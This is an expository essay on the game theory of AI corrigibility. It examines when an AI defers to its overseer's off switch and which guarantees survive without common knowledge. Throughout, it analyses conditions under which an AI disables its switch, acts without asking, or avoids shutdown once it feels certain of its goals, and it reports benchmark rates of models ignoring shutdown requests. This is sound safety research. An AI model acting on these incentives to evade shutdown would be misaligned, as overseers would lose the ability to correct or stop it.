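# Corrigibility guarantees when overseer and AI lack common knowledge

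## Shutdown as a game, and the levels of knowledge it assumes

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to let its overseer (the person or group holding the off switch) correct it or shut it down. Since 2016, researchers have used game theory to work out when an AI that pursues a goal would leave that switch alone. Some of their results amount to guarantees that, given certain payoffs and beliefs, the AI defers, meaning that it keeps the switch working and waits for the overseer to decide. Most of these results assume that the game is common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, know that the other side knows it, and so on without end. Actual overseers and AI systems know much less about each other, so it matters in practice which guarantees hold under weaker assumptions.

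### Why an AI might avoid shutdown

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four requirements. A corrigible system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, works with a narrower property: an agent is "shutdownable" if it shuts down when we want it to. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has this property trivially, because it does not know that anyone could shut it down and could not stop them anyway. Trouble starts with agents that know about the switch and can interfere with it. (Readers who dislike talk of programs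 "knowing" and "wanting" can take it, as Thornley suggests, to mean that the program acts as if it knew and wanted.)

The usual argument that an AI would resist shutdown doesn't assume a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. The same is true of almost any other goal. Soares and colleagues studied an obvious fix, which is to give the agent one utility function if nobody presses the shutdown button and another, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. They proved that the agent will accept a loss to make a press less likely if the reward is too low, and to get itself switched off if the reward is too high. In their example, the agent has no incentive to influence whether the button is pressed only when both cases offer the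 same expected utility. Thornley later proved related results for a wider class of agents.

Thorstad (2026) disputes the scope of this argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objecting that staying on may help with one goal without helping with the agent's goals as a whole, which could include respect for what people want. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the general idea with decision theory and found that even randomly selected desires produce some biases, including one towards preserving one's present desires, but these fall short of a universal drive to resist shutdown. The game-theoretic question requires only that an AI may have a reason to stay on and that its overseer cannot rule this out.

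Current models usually stop when told to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven models on them. When the models could check each request's signature, non-compliance ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across three sets of tasks. Without the signature check, it was mostly higher. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, went from 0% to 23% on one set of command-line tasks. An AI can therefore fail to stop because it does not know who sent the request. The models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with an unauthorised request planted in the data they were reading.

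### A game with incomplete information

The two-sided shutdown game is a toy example that introduces the vocabulary. The AI chooses Defer or Guard, where guarding means protecting itself against the shutdown switch. The overseer chooses Trust or Restrict. Defer and Trust are the cooperative choices. If both players cooperate, each gains 1. A player who cooperates alone loses 2, and a player who doesn't cooperate gets 0. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell, and the numbers are illustrative.

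| | Trust | Restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Guard | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

A best reply is an action that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given its beliefs about what the other will do. If the AI gives probability *p* to Trust, its expected payoff is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, from deferring and 0 from guarding. Defer is therefore a best reply when *p* is at least 2/3. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each is a best reply to the other. Defer with Trust and Guard with Restrict are this game's two equilibria in which neither side randomises.

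The threshold is 2/3 because the loss is twice the gain. With a gain of 1 and a loss of *L*, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*), so a loss of 9 requires 90% confidence and a loss of 0.1 requires about 9%. With no loss, the AI never does worse by deferring, whatever it believes about the overseer. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how much of the loss falls on the AI when the two sides fail to coordinate.

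So far each player has been unsure only of the other's choice, but in a game with incomplete information, players may also be unsure of the facts. John Harsanyi's method from the late 1960s, still the standard one, begins with a set of states, each a full description of whatever matters, such as whether the switch works and what each side has seen. Chance picks the state, and each player learns something about it. A player's type is its private information together with all its beliefs, including its beliefs about the other's beliefs. Both players start from the same probability distribution over states, called the common prior, so any later difference in their beliefs comes from a difference in what they have observed. A strategy assigns an action to every type. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type plays a best reply to the other player's strategy, given its beliefs about the state.

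Equilibrium requires each player's expectations about the other to be correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Bernheim and Pearce independently proposed a weaker condition in 1984. They called an action rationalizable if a player could choose it without contradicting common knowledge that everyone is rational. All four actions in the table meet this condition. The AI may guard because it expects Restrict, and it may expect Restrict because it thinks the overseer expects Guard. An equally coherent chain of expectations supports Defer. The AI may act on the second chain while the overseer acts on the first, in which case the AI defers while the overseer restricts, and the AI loses 2.

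### Knowledge, mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Suppose the AI runs a diagnostic on its off switch. If the switch works, the system sends the overseer a one-line report, and such reports occasionally get lost. If the switch is broken, no report goes out. There are three possible states:

1. The switch works and the report arrives.
2. The switch works and the report gets lost.
3. The switch is broken and there is no report.

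The AI sees the diagnostic's result but not the overseer's inbox, so it cannot tell state 1 from state 2. The overseer sees only the inbox, so it cannot tell state 2 from state 3. Each player's information thus partitions the states into cells, each made up of states the player cannot tell apart. The AI's partition is {1, 2}, {3}, and the overseer's is {1}, {2, 3}. A player knows a fact if it holds at every state in the cell that contains the true state. In symbols, player *i* knows *E* at state ω exactly when *H*ᵢ(ω) ⊆ *E*, where *H*ᵢ(ω) is *i*'s cell at ω and *E* is the set of states where the fact holds.

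Suppose state 1 is the true one. The AI knows that the switch works, since it works in both state 1 and state 2. The overseer knows it too, so the fact is mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it but may not know that the others do. The overseer also knows that the AI knows, because a report goes out only after the diagnostic has succeeded. But the AI does not know that the overseer knows, because it cannot rule out that the report got lost.

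A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever. Robert Aumann's 1976 definition avoids having to check infinitely many levels one by one. It starts at the true state, adds every state that some player cannot distinguish from it, and repeats this from each added state until no new states turn up. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state reached. (The set of states reached is a cell of the meet of the players' partitions, which is the finest partition that is at least as coarse as each player's own.) In state 1, the AI cannot rule out state 2, and in state 2 the overseer cannot rule out state 3, where the switch is broken. So in state 1 both sides know that the switch works, but this is not common knowledge, because the AI cannot rule out that the overseer thinks the switch may be broken.

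If the overseer and the AI had watched the diagnostic together on one screen, each one's information partition would have had the cells "works" and "broken", and a working switch would have become common knowledge at once. A public event can create common knowledge in one step, which a private message does not do.

The idea of common knowledge goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), although the sociologist Morris Friedell had already written a mathematical treatment. Lewis wanted to explain how people sustain conventions, including those of language, when several patterns of behaviour would serve equally well. He argued that people follow one pattern because it is common knowledge that everyone follows it and prefers to do so as long as the others do. He did not think fewer levels of knowledge were enough. Two people might coordinate because each thinks the other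 is an automaton that follows the pattern, but Lewis did not want to call that a convention, since it rests on false beliefs. His analysis concerned reasons to believe rather than knowledge, and he later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Later theorists took up the weaker reading with common *p*-belief, which replaces the certainty in the definition with probability *p*.

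### What a shutdown result may take for granted

An author who writes that "the game" is common knowledge may mean up to four different things.

1. The payoffs. Each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, knows that the other knows this, and so on. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) loosens this for AI players, who hold only beliefs about which of several games they are in. The human in that model still knows which game it is.

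2. The players' rationality. Each side chooses best replies, and this is common knowledge as well. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* loosens this too, by giving the AI players an estimate of how rationally the human will act. Common knowledge of payoffs and rationality together delivers only rationalizable actions, which in the two-sided game excludes nothing.

3. The prior. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let an AI learn a human's preferences from the human's choices. The AI starts out uncertain about those preferences, but the distribution that describes its uncertainty is common knowledge, and so is the amount of noise in the human's choices. This is a strong assumption. Aumann proved that two people with a common prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge.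 If an AI and its overseer openly and persistently disagree about how reliable the AI is, then they do not share a prior, or one of them is not updating correctly. Defenders of the common prior hold that only different information could justify different beliefs; critics reply that this merely restates the assumption. A trained network and a human being have no obvious reason to start from the same place.

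4. Which equilibrium the players are in. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the AI and the human see different parts of the situation and state outright that they take the game's structure to be common knowledge. They then study optimal policy pairs, the pairs of strategies with the highest expected payoff for the two together. How the two sides come to expect that pair from each other is a separate problem. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Thomas Schelling, a couple lose each other in a department store. Meeting on any floor is an equilibrium, so knowing the game and knowing that the other is sensible does not tell either of them where to go.

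### Two senses of survival

When one of these assumptions fails, a guarantee can still hold in a weak or a strong sense. It holds weakly if the cooperative equilibrium still exists, so players who expect cooperation have no reason to deviate. It holds strongly if cooperation is the only predicted outcome.

The diagnostic example shows how far apart these are. Suppose the switch is broken 30% of the time, 10% of reports get lost, and the payoffs are those in the table, except that an AI that finds its switch broken guards whatever the overseer does. The AI defers if the diagnostic succeeds, and the overseer trusts if a report arrives. An AI with a working switch assigns a 90% probability to the report arriving, well above the 2/3 it needs, so it defers. An overseer with a report knows that the AI has seen a good result, and trusts. An overseer without one assigns only about a 19% probability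 to the switch working (0.07 out of 0.37), and restricts. Every type is playing a best reply, so cooperation is a Bayesian equilibrium even though it is not common knowledge that the switch works. In 7% of cases, however, the AI defers while the overseer restricts, and the AI takes the loss. Always guarding and always restricting is also an equilibrium, so the guarantee holds only in the weak sense.

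If 40% of reports get lost, an overseer without a report assigns a probability of about 48% to a working switch. This is still below 2/3, so it restricts whatever it thinks the AI's strategy is. An AI with a working switch can then expect Trust with probability at most 60%, which is too low, so it guards. An overseer who receives a report can follow this reasoning, so it restricts too. The only remaining prediction is the bad outcome, in which the AI guards and the overseer restricts, even when the switch works and both sides know it.

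The existence of an equilibrium in which the AI defers gives little assurance to somebody who has to rely on the off switch. It shows that deferral is consistent with good reasoning on both sides, but not that the AI will defer. Having no such equilibrium is worse, because then even fully shared expectations cannot sustain cooperation.

The general theorems on these matters come from economics and concern abstract games without AI. No published paper appears to have applied the main ones to shutdown, so claims about what they imply for an overseer and an AI are largely derivations, like the two calculations above. The theorems are established, but their payoffs and information may not fit the case. The fit of the payoffs is the most doubtful. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an AI may act at once, switch itself off or defer to a human who shares its payoff, so a failure to coordinate lowers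 both sides' payoffs equally. In the two-sided game, the side that cooperated alone bears the loss, and that difference is enough to change the answer.

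## What the original off-switch result requires each side to believe

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell have an AI consider a single plan, such as booking a hotel for its overseer. The plan is worth *U* to her. She knows *U*, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI's goal is to maximize her payoff, so the two always receive the same payoff.

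The AI moves first and has three options:

- Act. The AI carries out the plan without giving her a chance to stop it, and both get *U*.
- Switch itself off. Both get 0.
- Defer. The AI proposes the plan and waits. She either lets it go ahead, and both get *U*, or switches the AI off, and both get 0.

### Why deferring pays

An overseer who chooses well allows the plan if *U* is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Deferring to her therefore yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, and its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Acting is worth E[*U*] and switching off is worth 0. Since max(*U*, 0) is never below *U* and never below 0, its average cannot be below either of theirs. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the gap between deferring and the better of the other two options:

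Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0) = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

The first term in the braces is the benefit the AI would forgo by switching itself off when the plan is good. The second is the harm it would do by acting when the plan is bad. If the AI thinks both cases are possible, Δ is positive and deferring is the single best choice.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a numerical example from Russell. An AI called Rob thinks a hotel's value to Alice could be anything from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

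The proof requires the overseer's decision to depend on *U*. If she pressed the switch at random, the AI's expected payoff from deferring would be a weighted average of its expected payoffs from acting and from switching itself off, so it could never exceed the better of the two.

### Who has to believe what

Once the AI has deferred, the overseer only has to compare *U* with 0. Even if she thinks that the AI is hostile or considers her foolish, her best choice is still to approve a good plan and stop a bad one. That choice does not depend on what she thinks the AI believes. The model does assume that the AI will carry out the plan it proposed and that the switch works. An overseer who doubted either assumption would no longer know the utility of approving the plan, and neither would one who sees only part of the situation, as in the game of Garber and colleagues.

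The AI has to predict the overseer's decision, which requires a belief about *U* and a belief about how well she chooses. Both are first-order beliefs, meaning that they concern facts about the world or the other player's preferences and competence. The AI doesn't have to consider what she believes about it, because her best choice doesn't depend on that. In the two-sided shutdown game, by contrast, the overseer trusts only if she expects the AI to defer, so the AI has to consider her expectations.

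Economists have studied this difference in the design of markets and votes. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, call a set of rules strategically simple if every participant can find an optimal choice using only first-order beliefs about the others' preferences and certainty that the others are rational. In one of their examples, a seller names a price, up to a fixed cap, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer needs no beliefs about the seller, and the seller needs only an estimate of what the buyer would pay. In a double auction, where both name a price at once, the seller has to guess the buyer's offer, which depends on the buyer's guess about the seller, and so on, possibly without end. Even in the simple sale, as *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out, the seller has no dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the buyer does, since the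 best price depends on the seller's estimate.

Börgers and Li proved that rules are strategically simple whenever one participant chooses among several procedures and each procedure gives the others a dominant strategy. The off-switch game has this structure, with the AI as the seller and the overseer as the buyer. This application is a derivation, and the match is inexact because participants in Börgers and Li's model know their own payoffs, whereas the AI's payoff depends on something that only the overseer knows. The AI therefore has to consider how her competence and *U* are related, but it still doesn't need any belief about her beliefs.

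The original result does not rest on common knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the AI's starting belief about *U* is accurate, but their proof does not require the overseer to know this, or the AI to know that she knows it. The result depends mainly on the AI's belief that the overseer chooses well. Whether deferral remains the only rationalizable choice under arbitrary errors in higher-order beliefs is a separate question.

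### How much confidence the AI needs

Let *U*, the value of the AI's action, be +6 or −4 with equal probability. Acting is worth 1 on average. Deferring to an overseer who always chooses well is worth 3, since she allows the +6 and stops the −4. Deferring to one who always errs is worth −2, since she stops the +6 and allows the −4. If the AI assigns probability *q* to her choosing well, deferring is worth 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 5*q* − 2. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting when *q* is at least 0.6.

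The 0.6 measures the AI's confidence in the overseer's judgement, whereas the 2/3 threshold in the two-sided game concerned whether she would trust the AI.

An overseer who is wrong every time is the worst case. With the same values of *U*, the AI needs less confidence if an unreliable overseer errs in a milder way:

| What an unreliable overseer does | Value of deferring to her | Confidence the AI needs that she is reliable |
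|---|---|---|
| Always chooses wrongly | −2 | 60% |
| Always refuses | 0 | 33% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 20% |
| Always approves | 1 | 0% |

An overseer who approves everything gives the AI no reason to bypass her, because deferring to her comes to the same thing as acting.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out a more general version. They objected that the original analysis included an irrational human, whom standard game theory does not allow. In her place they put a rational player with a random utility function, which is the human's own with some probability and its exact opposite otherwise. She has only two choices, so maximising the opposite function is the same as making a mistake. Deferring then beats acting exactly when

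P(*U* < 0) · *r*⁻ · |*e*⁻| > P(*U* ≥ 0) · (1 − *r*⁺) · *e*⁺

Here *r*⁻ and *r*⁺ are the probabilities that she chooses well when the plan is bad and when it is good, and *e*⁻ and *e*⁺ are the average payoffs in those two cases. The left side is the harm she can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the good she can be expected to block. (The inequality follows from the last line of the proof of their main theorem. The theorem as printed has *r*⁻ in a place where the proof has 1 − *r*⁻.)

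Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call a human who minimises her own utility unrealistic. They are right, but the minimiser is only a way to count mistakes, and the inequality holds whatever causes them. A more serious limitation is that the inequality uses average payoffs, which is correct only if her chance of error is the same for every good plan, however good, and the same for every bad plan, however bad. This assumption probably fails, because people tend to take more care when more is at stake.

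Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had allowed for this. Their "noisily rational" human approves a plan with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human, so she errs mostly when little is at stake. If the AI's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · P(correction)

where π′ is the rate at which her probability of approving rises with *U*, and a correction is any decision that overrides the AI's own best guess. For a given pattern of decisions, the AI has more reason to defer the less sure it is of *U*, and less reason the further its estimate lies from zero. Their example of a case where it should not defer is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is clear about its task, and it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

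An AI that is already fairly sure of its plan may need far more than 60% confidence in its overseer. In Neth's second example, the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so Rob is 90% sure that she wants it. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because the line is noisy or she is deceiving herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which drops below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

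Rob would still lose nothing by hearing her answer and then deciding for itself, but deferring binds Rob to the answer. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel even after a no, so it prefers not to be bound. Neth grants that this can be sensible if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the point of the off-switch game was to make an AI safe without anyone having to specify its goals correctly, and Neth sees no reason to think that specifying its starting beliefs is any easier.

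### When the AI's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a case in which the specification fails. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the wider framework behind the off-switch game, and in it an AI learns a person's goals from her behaviour. In Carey's case, a risky action is worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe action is worth 1. The human knows which value the risky action has. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign in the AI's reward function, making the AI compute +54 instead of the true −50. The AI does not know that such errors can occur.

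A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever she orders, because it always calculates a payoff above 1 for that action. In 5% of games she loses 50 as a result, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so her expected payoff is negative. A faulty AI has no incentive to obey a shutdown command, so giving her one does not help unless the AI is hard-coded to obey it. With hard-coding, she can order the safe action first and shut the AI down if it disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the state in which the command works if it can find a way to, and her expected payoff is then negative again.

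In this failure, the AI is wrong about a first-order matter, the payoff itself, and Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same trouble. Higher-order beliefs play no part. The overseer could know exactly which error the AI contained and still have no order that would stop it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, that works even if the rest of the system is full of mistakes, and that the AI has no incentive to remove.

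Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, later defined a guarantee that refers to the AI's behaviour rather than its beliefs. The AI must be obedient, shutting down whenever the overseer asks. It must ensure that she is vigilant, meaning that she asks whenever she should expect continuing to be worse than stopping. It must also be cautious, so that shutting it down would not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline. They proved that an AI that meets all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for her. The guarantee depends heavily on what the overseer knows. Whether she is vigilant depends on what the AI will actually do, so the less she knows about that, the more often she has to request shutdown as a precaution.

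### Costly questions and repeated play

Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, relaxed three other assumptions of the game: free feedback, a single round and a rational human. Answering questions takes the overseer's time and attention. If each question reduces the payoff by *c*, deferring to a reliable overseer in the +6 or −4 example is worth 3 − *c*, so the AI stops asking once *c* exceeds 2. In Neth's second example, Rob would stop at *c* = 0.5. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be close to useless, so an AI that takes the overseer's time into account will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave leave open whether this counts as incorrigible, since the robot would still shut down when told to.

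Freedman and Gleave then let the game run for 100 rounds with two possible plans. If the overseer rejects the first plan and orders a shutdown, the AI learns that the first plan is bad. The second may still be good, so the AI does better to stay on and propose it in the next round. They restore obedience by giving the overseer a third answer, "wait". If she chooses "off" when she could have said "wait", the AI can infer that neither plan is worth pursuing.

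Their last change concerns the human's competence. People make more mistakes about long conditional plans than about single actions, which gives the AI more reason to overrule them. One commenter on the post replied that human error does little harm if the AI knows exactly how people err, and that the main problem is an AI with a wrong model of the human. Carey's example supports the commenter, because the faulty AI in it fails however well the human chooses.

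Repetition also weakens the argument that the overseer needs no beliefs about the AI's beliefs. If the AI moves again after she answers, the effect of her answer depends on what the AI infers from it. She then has a reason to think about the AI's beliefs, and the AI has a reason to allow for this when it interprets her answer.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what can go wrong when the human moves first. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the human knows which. One of her two possible moves suits both shapes, so a robot that assumes she moves as if she were building alone learns little from it. If that robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, neither move will stop it from building that shape. A more sophisticated robot assumes that she considers what the simpler robot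 would conclude when she picks her moves, and it can work out her goal from the same move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in a certain class of games, the players need no deeper reasoning about each other's beliefs than this. Both players know the starting probabilities in these games.

### An AI that already knows what the overseer wants

The AI's incentive to defer comes from its uncertainty about *U*, which learning removes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the AI is certain of *U*, deferring is optimal only when the overseer is perfectly rational, and even then it is no better than doing the right thing without asking. An AI certain that its plan is worth +6 gets 6 by acting and 6*q* by deferring, where *q* is the probability that the overseer lets the plan go ahead, so it won't defer if it has any doubt about her judgement. Benavoli and colleagues found that if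 communicating with the overseer reduces utility, such an AI never defers, however rational she is. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy choices. An AI that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed this into a general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, which argues that an AI may have reason to avoid shutdown even before it is certain what people want. If it expects to learn this by watching them, it may do better to avoid shutdown now, finish learning, and then pursue the goal without them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded the premise, since in their game the AI can learn about *U* only from the overseer's decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the lack of other sources of information as a third condition for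 deferral, alongside calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

This condition can matter in the +6 or −4 example. Suppose the AI could disable its switch, give up 0.5 in utility to find out *U* for itself, and then choose. This option is worth 2.5, so deferring is best only if 5*q* − 2 is at least 2.5, which raises the confidence the AI needs in the overseer from 0.6 to 0.9.

A defender can reply that an AI that really knows *U* will do what the overseer wants, so she loses nothing when it stops deferring. The reply is good if the AI's certainty is justified. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on the dispute between MIRI and Russell's group at Berkeley, imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. Such an AI has reason to learn more about colours,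 but nothing it learns about them will show it that people don't want the paperclips.

Keeping the AI uncertain is another possible answer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the AI is most useful to the overseer when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and that the loss from extra uncertainty grows with the number of actions it can choose from. MIRI's objection raises a further difficulty. An AI that thought human behaviour revealed nothing about *U* could not learn enough to stop deferring, but it would have no reason to defer in the first place. An AI whose uncertainty no evidence could settle would average over the possibilities and behave as though it had a fixed goal.

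The theorem survives the objection, but it is useful only for AIs whose uncertainty covers the mistakes their designers made. An AI whose prior leads it to the wrong *U* also has an incentive to stop people from correcting the prior, for the same reason an AI with a fixed goal would resist a change to that goal.

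## When overseer and AI each hold private information

In the original off-switch game, the overseer knows *U*, and the AI knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. The second assumption often fails in real systems. An AI that has read a whole codebase or inspected a machine with its own sensors may know things about its plan that its overseer can't check. Garber and colleagues built the partially observable off-switch game to cover this case.

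The game begins with a randomly chosen state. The overseer and the AI each receive an observation that depends on the state, and neither sees the other's. Play then continues as in the original game. The AI can act (disabling the switch), turn itself off, or wait, which means deferring to the overseer. Both get the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the plan goes ahead. In every example below, the payoff is 0 if the plan doesn't go ahead.

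Garber and colleagues assume that the overseer and the AI have common knowledge of the possible states and their probabilities, the payoffs, and what each can observe. By studying optimal pairs of strategies, they in effect also assume that each side knows how the other will play.

### An AI that acts without asking

In their File Deletion Game, an overseer wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has a piece of code for the job, either legacy code that suits version 1.0 or modern code that suits version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code pays:

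| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the overseer refuses on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The expected payoff is therefore (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

With legacy code, both of those decisions are wrong, since she refuses the +3 and allows the −1. The AI can predict this, so it expects 1 from running legacy code and −0.5 from waiting, and does better to run it without asking. With modern code, her decisions are right both times, and the AI waits. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

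Both players in this game are rational and have identical preferences. The AI still disables its switch half the time because waiting is the only signal it can send the overseer, and waiting can't both leave the decision to her and tell her which kind of code the AI has. If the AI could tell her that separately, it could always wait, she would decide correctly in all four cells, and the expected payoff would be 2.

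Garber and colleagues argue that an AI bypassing its overseer for her own benefit is still a concern, because a payoff function may leave out part of what she cares about. An AI that disables its switch to maximise the function may then be doing something she would not want.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

The AI's observation is redundant if it adds nothing about the state to what the overseer's observation already reveals (in symbols, *O*ᴬ is independent of *S* given *O*ᴴ). Garber and colleagues proved that there is then an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits. If the overseer's observation is redundant instead, there is one in which the AI never waits. In both cases the better-informed side can make the decision, even if its information is far from complete. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case.

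If the AI's observation adds nothing to the overseer's, she doesn't need to know the AI's policy. The AI's decision to wait can depend only on its own observation, so it gives her no new information. It follows from the definition that she should judge the plan the same way whether the AI always waits or hardly ever does. But she must believe that the AI's observation is redundant. If she wrongly suspects that the AI has inside information, she may take waiting as a warning and refuse a good plan, and an AI that expects this has less reason to wait. The AI therefore needs a correct second-order belief about what she thinks it knows.

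A local version of the theorem appears to have a similar requirement. If the AI knows, whenever it makes certain observations, that the overseer knows what it saw, then there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI waits after making those observations.

### Why more information can mean less deferral

Between the two extremes, one might expect an AI to defer more as its overseer learns more, or as it learns less itself. Neither holds in general. A variant of the File Deletion Game has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

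| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the overseer sees only the first digit of the version number, she agrees on version 2 and refuses on version 1, where the average payoff from running the code is −0.75. The AI always waits for her decision, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the full number, she still refuses on version 1.0 but agrees on version 1.1, where the average is +0.5. These decisions are right for code B but wrong for code A, where she blocks a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allows a loss of 2 on version 1.1. The extra information therefore improves her decisions on average but makes them worse for code A, which the AI can identify. As a result, the AI runs code A without asking, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3.

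In the second example, an AI fixes bugs for a programmer who is either a novice or an expert. She knows which she is, and the AI sees how many bugs there are:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An AI that can distinguish few, some and many bugs acts alone only when there are many, where its help is always welcome. Otherwise it waits for the human, and a novice accepts its help while an expert refuses it. This gives the best result in every cell, with an average payoff of 11/6. If the AI can't tell "some" from "many", it has to treat them alike, and acting alone in both cases is worth more than asking in both. It then waits only when there are few bugs, so it defers less often and the average payoff drops to 5/3.

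Messages can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues let each side send one before anybody acts. The messages don't themselves affect payoffs. Economists call this cheap talk. In the paper's example, the AI makes one of three observations, two of which are rare. With only one possible message, it always waits. With two, it waits after a rare observation, using the message to tell the overseer which one it saw, and acts alone after the common one. With three, it can report exactly what it saw, so it can again wait every time. The rare observations can be arbitrarily rare, so one extra message can take the AI from always waiting to almost never waiting. (With the published payoffs, the AI would do equally well in the two-message case by always waiting and using the same message for the common observation and one of the rare ones. Raising one payoff slightly breaks this tie, so the claim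 stands.) Reducing the number of messages the overseer can send may also reduce deferral.

In optimal play, giving either side more information or allowing more messages never lowers the expected payoff. A designer who tracks only the expected payoff could therefore miss a fall in the AI's deferral to the overseer.

### What waiting tells the overseer

In the File Deletion Game, an overseer can infer that the code is modern when the AI asks for permission, but only if she knows that its policy is never to ask about legacy code. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a wider class of games in which a human and an AI share a payoff but see different things. Emmons and colleagues proved that a human who knows the AI's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even if the AI's actions hide some information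 from her. A calibrated guess at the policy is enough. They also point out that such games may have several optimal pairs of strategies, because the human and the AI can have more than one way to communicate.

A toy example shows what can then go wrong. The overseer sees row 1 or 2, the AI sees column L or M, and all four cells are equally likely. Running the plan pays:

| | L | M |
|---|---|---|
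| 1 | +4 | −5 |
| 2 | −5 | +4 |

Neither side's observation alone justifies running the plan, since every row and every column averages −0.5. The two sides can do better with a convention about what waiting means. If waiting means M, the AI waits when it sees M and switches itself off when it sees L, while the overseer agrees in row 2 and refuses in row 1. The plan then runs only at (2, M), for an expected payoff of 4/4 = 1. If waiting means L, the plan runs only at (1, L), and the expected payoff is also 1. No other pair of strategies has an expected payoff as high.

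If the AI follows one convention and the overseer follows the other, the plan runs in exactly one cell, which is a bad one, so the expected payoff is −5/4 = −1.25. Let *q* be the probability that a player assigns to the other sharing its convention. Following the convention has an expected payoff of *q* − 1.25(1 − *q*), or 2.25*q* − 1.25, while making sure the plan doesn't run has a payoff of 0. A player should therefore follow its convention only if *q* is at least 5/9, or about 56%.

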